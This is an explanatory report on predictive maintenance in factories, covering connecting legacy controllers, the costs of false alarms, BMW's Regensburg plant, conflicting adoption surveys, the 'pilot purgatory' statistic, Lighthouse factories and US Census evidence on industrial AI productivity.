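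Many older controllers use Modbus, a protocol from 1979 in which each reading is a plain number in a numbered register. Register 17 might contain 731. If someone still has the manual, an engineer can look up that this is a temperature in tenths of a degree Celsius, or 73.1°C. A controller from another maker might store the same temperature in register 204 as 164, in degrees Fahrenheit.

OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) is an open standard meant to solve this problem. A server program on the controller or a gateway next to it provides each reading with a name, a data type, a time stamp, a code that shows whether the reading is reliable and, optionally, a unit. Other software browses the server's list of readings and subscribes to the ones it needs, and the server then sends each new value. The two sides can encrypt the connection and check each other's identity with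 digital certificates.

A controller from 2005 predates OPC UA, so the plant needs a gateway that reads the old protocol and passes the values on in OPC UA. Kepware, which PTC sold to TPG, does this kind of translation. But an engineer still has to configure the gateway to read register 17, for example, as a temperature in tenths of a degree.

Even two machines that both support OPC UA may use different names for the same measurement, such as "Temp_1" and "MotorBearingT". Industry groups have agreed on standard names and structures for many kinds of machine, but these help only if the machine's maker has adopted them. Chui and colleagues thought compatibility was improving in factories, because large manufacturers had begun to demand it from equipment suppliers, but those demands don't change the machines the manufacturers already have.

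In the example plant, 1,000 motors with five signals each produce 5,000 signals. If an engineer takes ten minutes to find, name and check each one, the job takes 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. At €90 an hour, it costs €75,000.

The clocks in the controller and the vibration sensor also have to agree. Suppose a motor speeds up for two minutes at a time and the controller's clock is three minutes behind the sensor's. The software will match the strong vibration from the fast periods with low speed readings, and a healthy motor will appear to have a fault. A gateway can cause the same problem if it timestamps readings when they arrive instead of when the controller takes them.

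### Getting past the security review

Chui and colleagues point out that factories had some protection from online attacks because they weren't connected to the internet. A gateway that sends readings to the cloud removes part of that protection, so the plant's security staff will want to know who can log in to the gateway, who will update it and whether an attacker could use it to reach the controllers.

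Predictive maintenance is much easier to approve than a system that adjusts the machines itself, because the software only needs to read data. Engineers can put the gateway in a separate part of the network, prevent it from sending commands to the controllers and allow only outgoing connections.

Some companies objected to the cloud altogether. In McKinsey's 2015 survey, 57 percent of German companies were willing to outsource IT, but only 15 percent of those would consider servers anywhere in the world. In the United States, 83 percent were willing to outsource, and 19 percent of those would consider servers anywhere. Bain found that security was among customers' top concerns in both 2016 and 2018. It also found that companies worried about security more as they became more technologically advanced, so experience doesn't necessarily make the security review easier.

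### Training a model on very few failures

Once sensor readings are available, a data scientist can try to train a model to recognise a motor that is about to fail. The model needs examples of failures, and a well-run plant has few. If 50 identical pumps each fail once in five years, the plant records ten failures a year. Those are split among bearings, seals, windings and impellers, leaving two or three examples of each kind a year. Good maintenance makes the shortage worse, because a bearing that technicians replace every two years rarely wears out.

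The repair records may not help. A technician who fixes a pump on Thursday and closes the job on Monday with the note "pump OK" has recorded neither the cause nor the date of the failure. If the data scientist uses Monday as the failure date, the model is trained on several days of data in which a broken pump is labeled healthy.

Often the sensor data are missing too. McKinsey's 2015 report traced the data on an oil rig with about 30,000 measured signals. The rig never stored about 40 percent of the data, so nobody could train a model on those readings later. Only about 1 percent could go ashore for daily use, and staff used almost none of it to make decisions. They scheduled most maintenance at the intervals the equipment makers recommended. McKinsey described 99 percent of the data as lost, which exaggerates the waste, since a controller needs many readings only for an instant.

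When there are too few failures to train on, data scientists often train a model on normal operation and have it flag anything unusual. But unusual readings can have harmless causes. If an operator slows a conveyor to suit a new product, the motor's current and vibration change, and the model raises an alarm. Someone then has to enter the new setting or retrain the model.

A model that works on one motor may also fail on another of the same type. A motor on a concrete floor vibrates differently from one on a steel frame, even when both are in perfect condition.

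Manufacturers still complain about their data. Augury's *The State of Production Health 2026* (2026) reports that poor data quality has become the top obstacle to adopting AI, up 20 points in a year. Augury sells machine monitoring, so its respondents may not be typical. The increase could also mean that more manufacturers have got far enough with AI to discover how bad their data are.

### When the alarms pay for themselves

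Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms, because at any time most machines are healthy. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 motors will fail this month. The model detects 90 percent of them, and it also raises an alarm for 5 percent of the healthy ones:

true alarms = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alarms = 980 × 0.05 = 49

Technicians therefore inspect 67 motors and find a fault in 18 of them, or 27 percent. At €500 per inspection, they spend €33,500. If each avoided failure saves €10,000 after the cost of the planned repair, the plant saves €180,000, for a net gain of €146,500. If each saves only €1,500, the plant saves €27,000, for a net loss of €6,500. The plant breaks even if each avoided failure saves about €1,860.

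Twenty failures a month is a lot, since it means the average motor fails about every four years. A better-maintained plant might have only two a month. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of failures and the rate of false alarms.

| Failures per month | False-alarm rate (percent) | True alarms | False alarms | Inspection cost (€) | Saving per failure needed to break even (€) |
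|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 18 | 49 | 33,500 | 1,860 |
| 20 | 1 | 18 | 10 | 13,900 | 770 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.8 | 50 | 25,850 | 14,360 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 10 | 5,890 | 3,270 |

With two failures a month and 5 percent false alarms, the plant loses money even if each avoided failure saves €10,000. The same model on the same motors can therefore be a good investment for a badly maintained plant but a poor one for a well-maintained plant. A maintenance software vendor can't promise a return without knowing how often the customer's machines fail and what each failure costs.

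These figures also assume that the software checks each motor once a month. If it checks every motor daily and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones each time, it raises about 49 false alarms a day, or almost 1,500 a month. To stay at 49 a month, it can wrongly flag a healthy motor only about once in 600 checks.

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of the system. If sensors, gateways and engineering cost €600 per motor, the owner pays €600,000. At a gain of €146,500 a month, the plant recovers that in about four months. With two failures a month, 1 percent false alarms and €10,000 saved per failure, the gain is €12,110 a month and recovery takes more than four years. The first step matters because choosing only the motors whose failure would stop production can shorten that time considerably.

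### Turning an alarm into a repair

An alarm saves money only if someone acts on it in time. The maintenance software has to create a job for the right motor, which may be listed there under a different name than in the data platform. A planner then needs a technician, a spare bearing and a time when the line can stop. If the bearing takes two weeks to arrive and the motor fails in three days, the line still stops even though the alarm was correct. If only 12 of the 18 true alarms lead to a repair in time, the break-even saving rises from €1,860 to about €2,790 per failure.

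Technicians also have to trust the alarms. Those who find nothing wrong in 49 out of 67 inspections may reasonably start to give the alarms low priority. Technicians are also in short supply. In a 2026 survey by Fluke, a maker of test instruments, 78 percent of respondents named a lack of workforce skills as the main obstacle, according to Rallies' *Fluke Survey*.

A plant can therefore buy a lot of new technology without stopping less often. In a survey of 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders in the United States and Canada, described in Industry Today's *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor*, 79 percent said that unplanned downtime had stayed the same or got worse over the past year. MaintainX, which ran the survey, sells maintenance software and had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result. In its *The State of Industrial Maintenance 2026* (2026), 75 percent of leaders also reported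 a measurable return from AI within six months. The AI may have saved time on paperwork, or downtime may have been worse without it.

### Why the full installation costs more than the pilot suggested

When costs exceed the pilot's estimate, Chui and colleagues mainly blame the expense of installing sensors at scale and connecting them to old systems.

The example plant suggests how this happens. A sensible manager runs the pilot on 20 similar motors on a modern line, where one type of controller provides all the readings. An engineer can name 100 signals in two days, and someone can phone the maintenance team when a motor looks suspicious. If the manager then multiplies the pilot's cost by 50 to budget for 1,000 motors, the budget leaves out the other protocols, the missing manuals, the hard-to-reach machines and the link to the maintenance software. The plant also has to change batteries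 and retrain models for as long as it uses the system.

Some costs per motor fall as the plant monitors more motors. The plant needs only one data platform and one security design, and an engineer who has learned to read one type of controller can reuse the method on others of that type. Whether the average cost per motor rises or falls depends largely on how similar the motors are. An old plant that bought each machine from whichever supplier was cheapest at the time probably has many different motors, so its average cost is more likely to rise.

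### BMW's plant in Regensburg

BMW's car plant in Regensburg, Germany, opened in 1986, so it is a reasonable test of what an older factory can do. According to the World Economic Forum, data analysis and predictive maintenance there cut unplanned downtime by 25 percent on the presses that stamp sheet metal into body panels.

The evidence for this is thin. The figure comes from the plant itself and appears as one line in a table, with no starting level. The size of the gain is therefore unclear, since a quarter of 100 hours is much more than a quarter of eight. The Forum was also looking for outstanding factories, so the result doesn't show what a typical manufacturer could expect.

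In the BMW press release *Smart maintenance using artificial intelligence*, Graser describes software that monitors the conveyors carrying cars through assembly at the same plant. It checks for odd power consumption, irregular movements and barcodes that are hard to read. When it finds a problem, it sends a warning to the maintenance control centre, which assigns it to the technician on duty. The technician can take the faulty carrier off the line and repair it elsewhere while production continues.

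The system prevents at least 500 minutes of stoppages a year. At one car every 57 seconds, that is about 526 cars, or roughly half a day's production. Chui and colleagues give the plant's annual target as more than 300,000 vehicles, so the gain is less than 0.2 percent of output. BMW could probably have made up some of those cars later with overtime. The saving is still worth having for a plant of this size because the system cost so little. The conveyors were already sending the necessary data, so BMW added no sensors and paid only for storage, computing and its own staff's time.

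Even so, the project manager and his colleagues had worked on the system for six years by the time of the press release, and it covered about 80 percent of the main assembly lines. It couldn't yet estimate how long a faulty part would last, which BMW named as its next goal. The company now also requires new conveyors to be compatible with predictive maintenance. That will make later installations easier, but only as BMW replaces its old equipment.

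Several conditions at BMW favoured the technology. A stopped assembly line means dozens fewer cars built each hour, so avoiding a failure is worth a lot. The company also has many similar machines doing the same task, which eases the shortage of examples. BMW Group's *Predictive maintenance* says that each of the company's welding guns makes about 15,000 spot welds a day, and that BMW collects data from guns around the world. A workshop with three welding guns would have far less data.

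BMW could also afford its own software platform, which connects more than 3,000 machines, robots and transport systems at Regensburg. Automotive Logistics' *WEF names BMW Regensburg manufacturing lighthouse* reports that the platform took time and money to build but cut the time to deploy a new application by 80 percent. Suppose a platform costs €2 million and reduces the cost of each application from €100,000 to €20,000. It would pay for itself after 25 applications. BMW can find that many uses across its plants, but a small supplier would not have enough.

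### What other manufacturers gained

NIST studied a wider range of manufacturers. Among establishments that mostly do maintenance before machines break down, NIST found that the half using the most predictive maintenance had 15 percent less downtime and an 87 percent lower defect rate than the rest.

The figure for downtime is plausible, but the one for defects is too large to credit to maintenance alone. NIST found an association, and factories that use predictive maintenance probably also have better managers, newer machines and stricter quality control. *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, by Thomas and Weiss of NIST, estimates the yearly costs and losses associated with maintenance in US manufacturing at $222 billion on average, but says the costs and benefits of advanced maintenance are not well understood.

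Owners might also hesitate because most of the forecast value is hard to verify. In McKinsey's forecast, Chui and colleagues expect 55 percent of the value of predictive maintenance to come from machines lasting longer, and only 27 percent from machines stopping less often. A plant manager can count stoppages within a year, but it may take ten years or more to learn whether a motor has lasted longer, and by then nobody will know how long it would have lasted without predictive maintenance.

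### How many manufacturers use it

In the 2021 review, McKinsey estimated that about 10 percent of manufacturers worldwide used predictive maintenance at scale, and thought that 55 to 70 percent could do so by 2030. To reach that range by rising the same number of percentage points each year, adoption would have to be 35 to 43 percent in 2026. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, and on such an S-shaped curve the 2026 figure would be about 30 to 38 percent.

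Surveys disagree about the actual figure, partly because they ask different questions. The table combines Fluke's results with the surveys that Reliamag compared with official European figures.

| Survey | Year | Respondents | What the figure covers | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC and Mainnovation | 2017 | 280 firms in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands | Firms that rate themselves at the top level, with machine learning on large datasets | 11 |
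| Plant Engineering | 2018 | US industrial plants | Any predictive maintenance | 51 |
| Plant Engineering | 2020 | US industrial plants | Predictive maintenance with analytics tools | 40 |
| Eurostat | 2021 | EU enterprises with at least ten people, most industries | Connected sensors for maintenance based on a machine's condition | 7 |
| MaintainX | 2025 | 1,320 maintenance professionals in the US and Canada | Predictive maintenance in use | 27 |
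| Fluke | 2026 | More than 600 managers and maintenance professionals in the US, UK and Germany | Predictive maintenance, as opposed to reactive or proactive | 18 |

The high figures from Plant Engineering, a trade magazine, include simple methods. Reliamag points out that a technician who makes a monthly round with a thermal camera counts as a user of predictive maintenance. That can be good maintenance, but it doesn't need connected machines and isn't what McKinsey was forecasting. The PwC figure is too narrow, because it leaves out plants that predict failures well without machine learning.

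Eurostat's figure includes shops and hotels, so the rate among manufacturers could be higher. The breakdown by size is more informative, with about 21 percent of large enterprises using connected sensors for maintenance, compared with about 6 percent of small ones. *The Present Status and Future Growth of Maintenance in U.S. Manufacturing* (Jin, Siegel and colleagues) also reports large differences by company size, based on a pilot survey for NIST. These differences fit the costs described above, many of which are the same for 50 motors as for 1,000.

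NIST's Machinery Maintenance Survey measured the mix of maintenance within each establishment. Reactive maintenance, done after something breaks, was still the most common, averaging 45.7 percent of the total, followed by preventive maintenance at 31.8 percent and predictive maintenance at 17.3 percent. These figures don't show how many plants had a connected system.

The two newest figures are both below the path to McKinsey's range, and both come from companies that would benefit from higher adoption. Fluke's figure doubled in a year, from 9 to 18 percent, while MaintainX's fell from 30 percent in 2024 to 27 percent. *UK manufacturers boost predictive maintenance to 22%* (Tarre, 2026) reports an even larger rise in Britain than Fluke's. Fluke's three categories add up to 99 percent, so it probably assigned each company to its main approach. If so, the 18 percent leaves out companies that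 use predictive maintenance on only a few machines. Without an independent survey that repeats the same question, it is hard to tell whether adoption has sped up.

Firms' plans have been a poor guide to adoption. Reliamag reports that 60 percent of firms in PwC's 2018 survey planned or intended to adopt the most advanced form of predictive maintenance. MaintainX's 2025 figure and Fluke's 2026 figure measure adoption more loosely, yet both are less than half that. To reach the bottom of McKinsey's range by 2030, adoption would have to rise by about six percentage points a year from MaintainX's figure, or about nine from Fluke's.

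## Pilot projects that did not spread, and the factories where they did

BMW's conveyor monitoring took six years to reach about 80 percent of the main assembly lines at one plant, and many manufacturers never took a system that far. In McKinsey's 2021 review, Chui and colleagues blamed slow adoption in factories partly on the fact that more than 70 percent of manufacturers failed to get past pilots. Consultants and trade journalists have repeated that number for years, usually with the phrase "pilot purgatory", but the original result was less dramatic.

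### Where the 70 percent came from

A January 2018 white paper by the World Economic Forum and McKinsey found that more than 70 percent of industrial companies were either just starting out or "unable to go beyond the pilot stage", as quoted in Gerke (2018), *How to ‘Escape IIoT Pilot Purgatory’*. Only 29 percent had begun to roll out new technology across their production. Another 41 percent were running pilots at a single site or business unit, and 30 percent had not started or were just about to. The 70 percent combines the last two groups, so it includes many companies that had never run a pilot.

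A year later, the World Economic Forum wrote that more than 70 percent of companies were "in pilot purgatory". The same paragraph gave the figures of 29 and 30 percent, which leave at most 41 percent of companies still piloting. Some of these had probably just begun. The Forum reported that 28 percent of pilots lasted more than two years. If that share applies to the companies still piloting, about 11 percent of all companies had been piloting for more than two years.

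The meaning of the number then changed as it spread. McKinsey's *It's the last IT/OT mile that matters* applies it to projects, with companies "failing to capture value from 70 percent of their pilots", which is a very different claim. The average company in the survey was running eight pilots, so if each had an independent 30 percent chance of reaching scale, only 6 percent of companies would have no success. IndustryWeek's *8 reasons why your IIoT project stuck pilot purgatory* reported a figure for how many pilots last more than a year as 84 percent of companies being stuck. In 2021, McKendrick's *Three-Fourths of Intelligent Factory Initiatives Stuck in Pilot Stages* still reported the original claim, which was by then more than three years old.

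It is also unclear whom McKinsey surveyed. Gerke describes one survey of over 300 experts and another of over 100 IoT practitioners, while McKinsey's *Industrial Internet of Things 2019 Impact and Adoption* attributes the pilot data to 301 practitioners. Either way, people who work on the technology are likely to come from companies that are trying it. Digitalisation World's *Industry 4.0* reports a YouGov survey of 1,452 European decision-makers which found that only 23 percent of companies had started to digitize production, so the usual problem in Europe may have been that companies had not begun.

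The slogan may be older than the survey. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco Study* (2017) mentions an April 2017 talk by Hugo Fiennes of the IoT supplier Electric Imp, titled "Why are 70% of IoT Projects Stuck in PoC Purgatory?" PoC stands for proof of concept, a small first test of whether an idea works.

### Other counts of stalled projects

Cisco (2017) surveyed 1,845 IT and business managers in the United States, Britain and India, all from organizations already working on IoT. These organizations included local governments, shops and hospitals as well as manufacturers. Under the headline "Close to Three-Fourths of IoT Projects Are Failing", Cisco reported that 60 percent of IoT initiatives stalled at the proof of concept.

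The headline seems to come from another result, that only 26 percent of companies had an initiative they considered a complete success. If so, it counts projects that achieved most of their aims as failures. An executive writing on Cisco's blog instead described the 26 percent as the share of successes among the 40 percent of projects that survived the first stage. That would mean only about 10 percent of all projects succeeded. But Cisco also reported that respondents considered two thirds of completed projects a success, which is hard to reconcile with the blog.

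The blog post promoted a Cisco platform that would take projects "past proof of concept", and McKinsey sells advice on the same problem, so reporting a high failure rate helps both companies attract customers. That weakens the usual reason for giving a supplier's admission that customers are stuck more weight than its success stories.

Other suppliers and consultancies got very different results. Capgemini's *Unlocking the business value of IoT in operations*, apparently from about 2017, counts organizations that had not got past a proof of concept or beyond a single site. Microsoft's *IoT's promise will be unlocked by addressing skills shortage, complexity and security* counts projects that failed at the proof of concept. Rockwell Automation's *Digitalisation how far has it come* reports a Forrester study that used "pilot purgatory" only for companies that never took a pilot further.

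| Source | What the figure counts | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gerke, from the 2018 white paper | Companies still piloting or not yet started | 71 |
| Gerke, from the 2018 white paper | Companies still piloting | 41 |
| Capgemini | Organizations not past a proof of concept or one site | Over 60 |
| Cisco | Initiatives that stalled at the proof of concept | 60 |
| Microsoft | Projects that failed at the proof of concept | 30 |
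| Rockwell Automation | Companies that never took a pilot further | 8 |

Forrester's 8 percent and Capgemini's figure of over 60 percent may reflect much the same situation. In the Forrester study, another 57 percent of companies had successfully implemented one or two projects. If each of those companies had confined its projects to one site, they would be counted with the 8 percent under Capgemini's definition, for a total of 65 percent.

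Bain's *Beyond Proofs of Concept* compares survey responses from 391 customers in 2016 and 474 in 2018. *Industrial IoT Customers Show Tempered Optimism* (Schallehn and Schorling, 2019) reports that companies had more proofs of concept in 2018 than customers had expected two years earlier, yet customers now had lower expectations for 2020. Companies learned from these experiments that the work was harder than they had thought, so the growing number of pilots was not a sign of faster adoption. Customers still had high hopes for the long term, so they seem to have postponed their plans more than abandoned them.

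Fewer customers worried about returns in 2018, and Bain suggests that early projects may have satisfied them. Another possible explanation is that the survey results left out disappointed customers. Bain's *Choosing the Right Platform for the Industrial IoT* omits 80 decision-makers who were not considering the technology from a chart of the 2016 survey. If Bain did the same in 2018, it would have excluded companies that had tried the technology and given up because of poor returns, making the remaining ones look more satisfied.

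### How a working pilot stalls

Suppose a company with 20 plants tests a monitoring system at its most modern one. Headquarters pays for the test from an innovation budget, and the system works. When that budget ends, each of the other plants has to spend €250,000 of its own money and stop production for two days, which costs another €100,000. The system then saves each plant €200,000 a year.

The system is a good investment for the company because it pays for itself in less than two years. But if it runs for only the last six months of the first year, it saves €100,000 and leaves the plant €250,000 worse off that year. A plant manager whose bonus depends on the year's results would rather wait, and faces the same choice the next year. Meanwhile, an executive at headquarters can already present the pilot as a success. Unless headquarters pays for the installation or adjusts the plant's targets,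 a system that would benefit every plant can remain in only one. Bain describes a similar problem with new IoT businesses, which companies hesitate to expand when doing so might mean missing profit targets or taking sales from existing products.

Factory engineers and IT staff must also cooperate on a rollout, but their priorities differ. According to McKinsey's article on the "last mile", the engineers try not to disturb a system that works, while IT staff prefer established suppliers. It can be reasonable for an engineer to refuse to connect a controller that has run without trouble for ten years, and for an IT manager to reject the small supplier whose software worked in the pilot. At one site McKinsey examined, the production-management system deleted 90 percent of its data every 30 days, except what the plant needed for reports to major customers. That saves storage, and whoever ran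 the system may have had no reason to keep data that only another department could use.

These groups also disagree on whether a project has worked. In Cisco's survey, 35 percent of IT managers called their IoT initiatives a complete success, compared with 15 percent of business managers. An IT manager may be satisfied once the data arrives reliably, while a business manager wants to see lower costs.

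de Boer (2018), in *Five Steps to Get Out of Pilot Purgatory*, gives examples from his work as a McKinsey partner. The IT department of a pharmaceutical manufacturer had spent more than three years investing in new production technology without any knowledge of the supply chain, while business units ran their own pilots without IT. It took a meeting of the company's senior executives for them to accept that they had wasted resources. Another manufacturer had three plants that it was proud of and hundreds of others. Its IT systems could not support the more than 35 uses it considered important, so there was little to copy from the three plants to the rest. De Boer names neither company, and he leads the part of McKinsey that sells help with such problems, so these are illustrations and say little about how common the problems are.

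His third example is a maintenance crew that did not act on a predictive system's warnings. The technicians could not bring themselves to replace a part that had a 10 percent chance of lasting another few months. If the system's 90 percent estimate of failure was accurate, they were almost certainly wrong to wait. Even if waiting saved the whole cost of a replacement one time in ten, it would save money overall only if a breakdown cost less than about 11 percent more than a planned repair. But the technicians had to take the estimate on trust, and after an early replacement they could see the good part they had thrown away but not the breakdown they had prevented.

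Someone has to keep retraining the model after a rollout. A data scientist from headquarters may do this during the pilot but then move to the next project, and the plant may have no budget for a successor. The company could then record a successful pilot and rollout and still have nothing in use three years later.

Workers may also object, sometimes for good reason. One factory that the World Economic Forum selected as a model listed a real-time ranking of its operators' performance among its leading digital projects, with a 64 percent gain in labor productivity. Sensors installed to monitor machines can often monitor the people who run them too. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its employees' elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A company that runs a pilot with volunteers and consults the works council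 only before the rollout may have to redesign the system or negotiate for months.

A shortage of skilled staff seems to explain fewer failures, though companies often mention it. Microsoft found that 30 percent of projects failed at the proof-of-concept stage in companies that lacked the right team, compared with 25 percent in companies that had one.

### The Global Lighthouse Network

The World Economic Forum and McKinsey set up the Global Lighthouse Network in 2018 to recognize factories that had moved beyond pilots. For the first round, they scanned more than 1,000 leading manufacturers, contacted over 150 of the most advanced and visited the sites those companies proposed. A panel of experts then chose 16. To qualify, a factory needed significant results, several digital uses working together, a technical platform that could support more, and well-managed training and change.

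The Global Lighthouse Network had 238 sites by June 2026, 15 of them new, according to the World Economic Forum's *Insights from the Global Lighthouse Network*. McKinsey's *The continuing evolution of the Global Lighthouse Network* counts 16 new sites, but 15 is consistent with the total of 223 in the Forum's *Global Lighthouse Network* (2026), published that January. China had 101 of those 223 sites, or 45 percent, according to TMTPost's *China Tops Global Lighthouse Factory Rankings, WEF Says* (2026).

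The reported gains are large. The 12 sites that joined in September 2025 raised labor productivity by 40 percent on average and cut lead times by 48 percent. At Schneider Electric's plant in El Paso, which joined in 2026, on-time deliveries rose from 61 to 97 percent.

Procter & Gamble's plant at Rakona in the Czech Republic, which was founded in 1875 and makes dishwashing products and fabric enhancers, was among the first 16. Workers used to send samples from each batch to a laboratory, and if one failed, the plant had to scrap or rework the whole batch. Now sensors measure properties such as acidity, colour and viscosity during production, and the line can stop as soon as one is wrong. This halved rework and complaints and let the plant release products 24 hours sooner. The plant tried the system on a new line before extending it to the old ones.

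Rakona also uses packing and supply-chain tools that Procter & Gamble developed centrally for use at many plants. Central development avoids part of the problem in the 20-plant example, because no single plant has to pay to develop a tool that others will use. Rakona trained its staff and brought in students and start-ups for skills it lacked.

Rold, an Italian maker of door locks for washing machines, has 250 employees. It bought standard technology, hired three programmers and worked with universities. Operators receive machine alarms on smartwatches, record the reasons for stoppages and suggest new features. Overall equipment effectiveness, which combines machines' running time, speed and output of good parts, rose by 11 percent. Rold says this drove revenue growth of 7 to 8 percent between 2016 and 2017. Managers in a company this small are close to the factory floor and see both the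 disruption and the savings, so Rold had less of an incentive problem than a company with hundreds of plants.

The Forum found that the first 16 sites had several practices in common. Managers linked digital projects to a business strategy, trained workers and involved them in the design. Teams tested ideas within weeks and then improved them. Each factory also sent its data to a central store through standard connections, so each new use cost little to add. On average, a site had 10 to 15 uses at an advanced stage and another 10 to 15 in development.

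### How much the Lighthouses prove

The Forum presents these practices as reasons for the factories' success, but this reasoning is partly circular. The panel required strong performance in managing change, building skills and working with partners, so the winners all had these strengths. To find out whether the practices helped, the Forum would also have had to look for them in factories that failed.

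Choosing factories for their results also exaggerates what the technology achieved. Suppose it raises productivity by 5 percent at each of 1,000 factories. Other changes, such as new products and fuller order books, also raise or lower productivity, and the results follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of factories within 15 percentage points of the average. The best 16 would then report an average gain of about 43 percent, even though the technology contributed only 5 points at each. The real panel considers more than productivity, so the bias may well be smaller, but a reported average of 40 percent is a poor guide to the gain at the next factory.

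Demand was probably one of these other influences. Rold had more orders than it could fill, so it could sell any extra output. Rakona expanded between 2014 and 2016, and Bosch's plant in Wuxi, China, faced a 200 percent increase in demand. At least two more of the first 16 sites were responding to growing demand. A busy plant usually gets more output from each worker even without new software, and a growing one can install equipment in new lines without stopping old ones. Rakona's productivity rose by 160 percent in three years, probably in part because of higher volume. A manufacturer with falling orders, like many in Germany in recent years, would gain less from the same system.

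The factories also supply much of the evidence on their own performance. The Forum visited them to document its findings, but it published no comparison with similar plants. It gave no figure for the gain from about a fifth of the roughly 80 leading uses at the first 16 sites.

Independent experts choose the sites, and McKinsey says that outside advisers do not influence the result. The network's advisory board includes McKinsey and four companies that each had a factory among the first 16 (Siemens, Schneider Electric, Aramco and Foxconn Industrial Internet). This does not prove favouritism, because large manufacturers would be strong candidates anyway. But McKinsey popularized the diagnosis of pilot purgatory, helped found the network of model factories and sells help to companies that want to copy them.

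The network's growth from 16 to 238 sites depends on how many factories apply and how many the panel accepts, so it doesn't measure adoption either. The Forum also added award categories for customer service and talent in 2025. Even if the 1,000 manufacturers scanned for the first round had only ten plants each, 238 sites would be about 2 percent of their plants.

The Lighthouses are better evidence of what is possible. Most were existing factories, so old buildings and machines don't rule out large-scale use, and Rold shows that a small company can manage it.

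### When stopping was the right decision

Companies run pilots to find out whether a system is worth its cost, and sometimes it won't be. The word "purgatory" wrongly implies that every pilot ought to lead to a rollout.

Suppose a rollout costs €2 million, with a 30 percent chance of bringing in €5 million and a 70 percent chance of bringing in only €1 million. A company that always goes ahead without testing earns €200,000 per project on average. If a €100,000 pilot reliably reveals which case applies, the company can stop the bad projects and earn €800,000 on average after paying for the pilots. It would stop 70 percent of its projects at the pilot stage, which a consultant might well mistake for a failure to scale.

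Some of the reasons companies gave for stalling fit this explanation. Microsoft found that projects often failed at the proof of concept because implementation was expensive or the financial benefit unclear. McKinsey's respondents cited investments that were hard to justify and a lack of resources and knowledge. De Boer admired an oil company that allowed work only on projects worth at least $100 million, a rule that must stop many ideas before they become pilots. In Cisco's survey, 64 percent agreed that lessons from stalled or failed projects had helped speed up their organization's investment in IoT.

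A manager who calls a pilot's benefits "unclear" in a survey may have measured the savings and found them too small, which would make stopping a sound decision. But the manager may also have never measured them, or have avoided a good project because another department would get the credit. The surveys don't separate these cases, so nobody knows what share of the stalled pilots should have gone ahead. It would help to know whether the company set a deadline and a required saving before it began, because a pilot that continues for years without either looks more like inertia.

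A long pilot can be justified, since machines may fail too rarely to show quickly whether the system works. In a well-maintained plant where two of 1,000 motors fail each month, a pilot on 20 motors would see about one failure in two years. The manager would then have little evidence for either expanding the system or dropping it, and would have done better to test it on more motors from the start.

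## Early AI in American factories, 2017 to 2022

Most of the evidence on stalled pilots came from consultants and suppliers, who rarely measured whether a plant became more productive after adopting a technology. For AI, the US Census Bureau has better data. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson worked with the Bureau on survey questions about AI, then matched the answers to official records of each plant's output, workers and equipment. Their paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), reports that plants with more AI were at first less productive, especially if they were old, and that firms that adopted it early later grew somewhat faster. The study is preliminary, and Brynjolfsson had helped develop the theory it tests, but the economists had no product to sell, and the law required plants to answer the survey.

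### How many plants used AI

Plant managers usually answered the main survey, which covered 2021. It defined AI as a machine-based system that can learn about its environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Respondents reported whether the plant used AI for six tasks, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. In a separate set of questions, they reported whether it used particular technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. A manager who didn't know what technology the maintenance software used could therefore still report AI in one set of questions or the other.

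Of the roughly 28,500 plants in the analysis, 22.8 percent used any AI. Weighted by the share of each plant's production that relied on AI, the figure was 8.0 percent, which implies that plants using AI relied on it for about 35 percent of their production on average. Counting only the particular technologies, 12.6 percent of plants used AI, and the weighted figure was 2.3 percent.

Even 22.8 percent is probably too high for American factories as a whole. McElheran and colleagues weight their sample to represent about 300,000 plants, but according to the Census Bureau's *Methodology*, the survey left out about 187,000 small and medium-sized single-plant companies. Weights can't fully correct for a group missing from the sample. If the missing plants used AI at half the rate of the other 102,000 or so, the overall share would be about 15 percent.

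Ninety-one percent of plants stored at least some information digitally, so a lack of digital data does not explain the low rate of AI use. About 65 percent used predictive analytics, meaning forecasts from ordinary statistical models, and these plants were much more likely to use AI too. Plants that spent more on cloud computing or tracked their production targets closely also used more AI, while older plants used less. Plants' spending on their own computers made no difference.

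A plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that a lack of organizational readiness was a key barrier. It could also mean that AI's value was doubtful, since productive plants would then have had no more reason than others to buy it.

The survey also asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI.

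| Obstacle | Plants (percent) |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43.2 |
| No application or business use | 28.4 |
| Lack of expertise | 12.3 |
| Employee attitudes | 9.4 |
| Uncertainty about regulation or standards | 1.0 |
| None, AI already widely used | 5.5 |

The percentages add up to 99.8, so each manager probably gave one main answer. A manager who chose cost may have had other problems as well.

### The productivity J-curve

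*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a useful technology might lower productivity at first, as seems to have happened when factories electrified. Companies that adopt a technology with many uses, such as the computer, have to redesign processes, train staff and write software. This work has lasting value, but national accounts measure it poorly. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later, when the benefits arrive. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

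Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 pumps a month. For a year, ten workers leave the production line to redesign it around new software. Output falls to 900 pumps a month, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, even though the ten workers are building something useful. When they return, the factory makes 1,150 pumps a month. Measured productivity is 15 percent higher than at the start, but part of that gain is the return on a year of work that was never recorded as an investment.

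Now suppose that all 100 workers stay on the line, but the new software sets the machines poorly and 100 pumps a month are scrapped. Measured productivity again drops by 10 percent, but this time the loss is real. The difference matters to a forecaster because a real loss gives managers a good reason to wait until others have learned how to use the technology, while a measurement problem means companies are doing better than measured productivity indicates.

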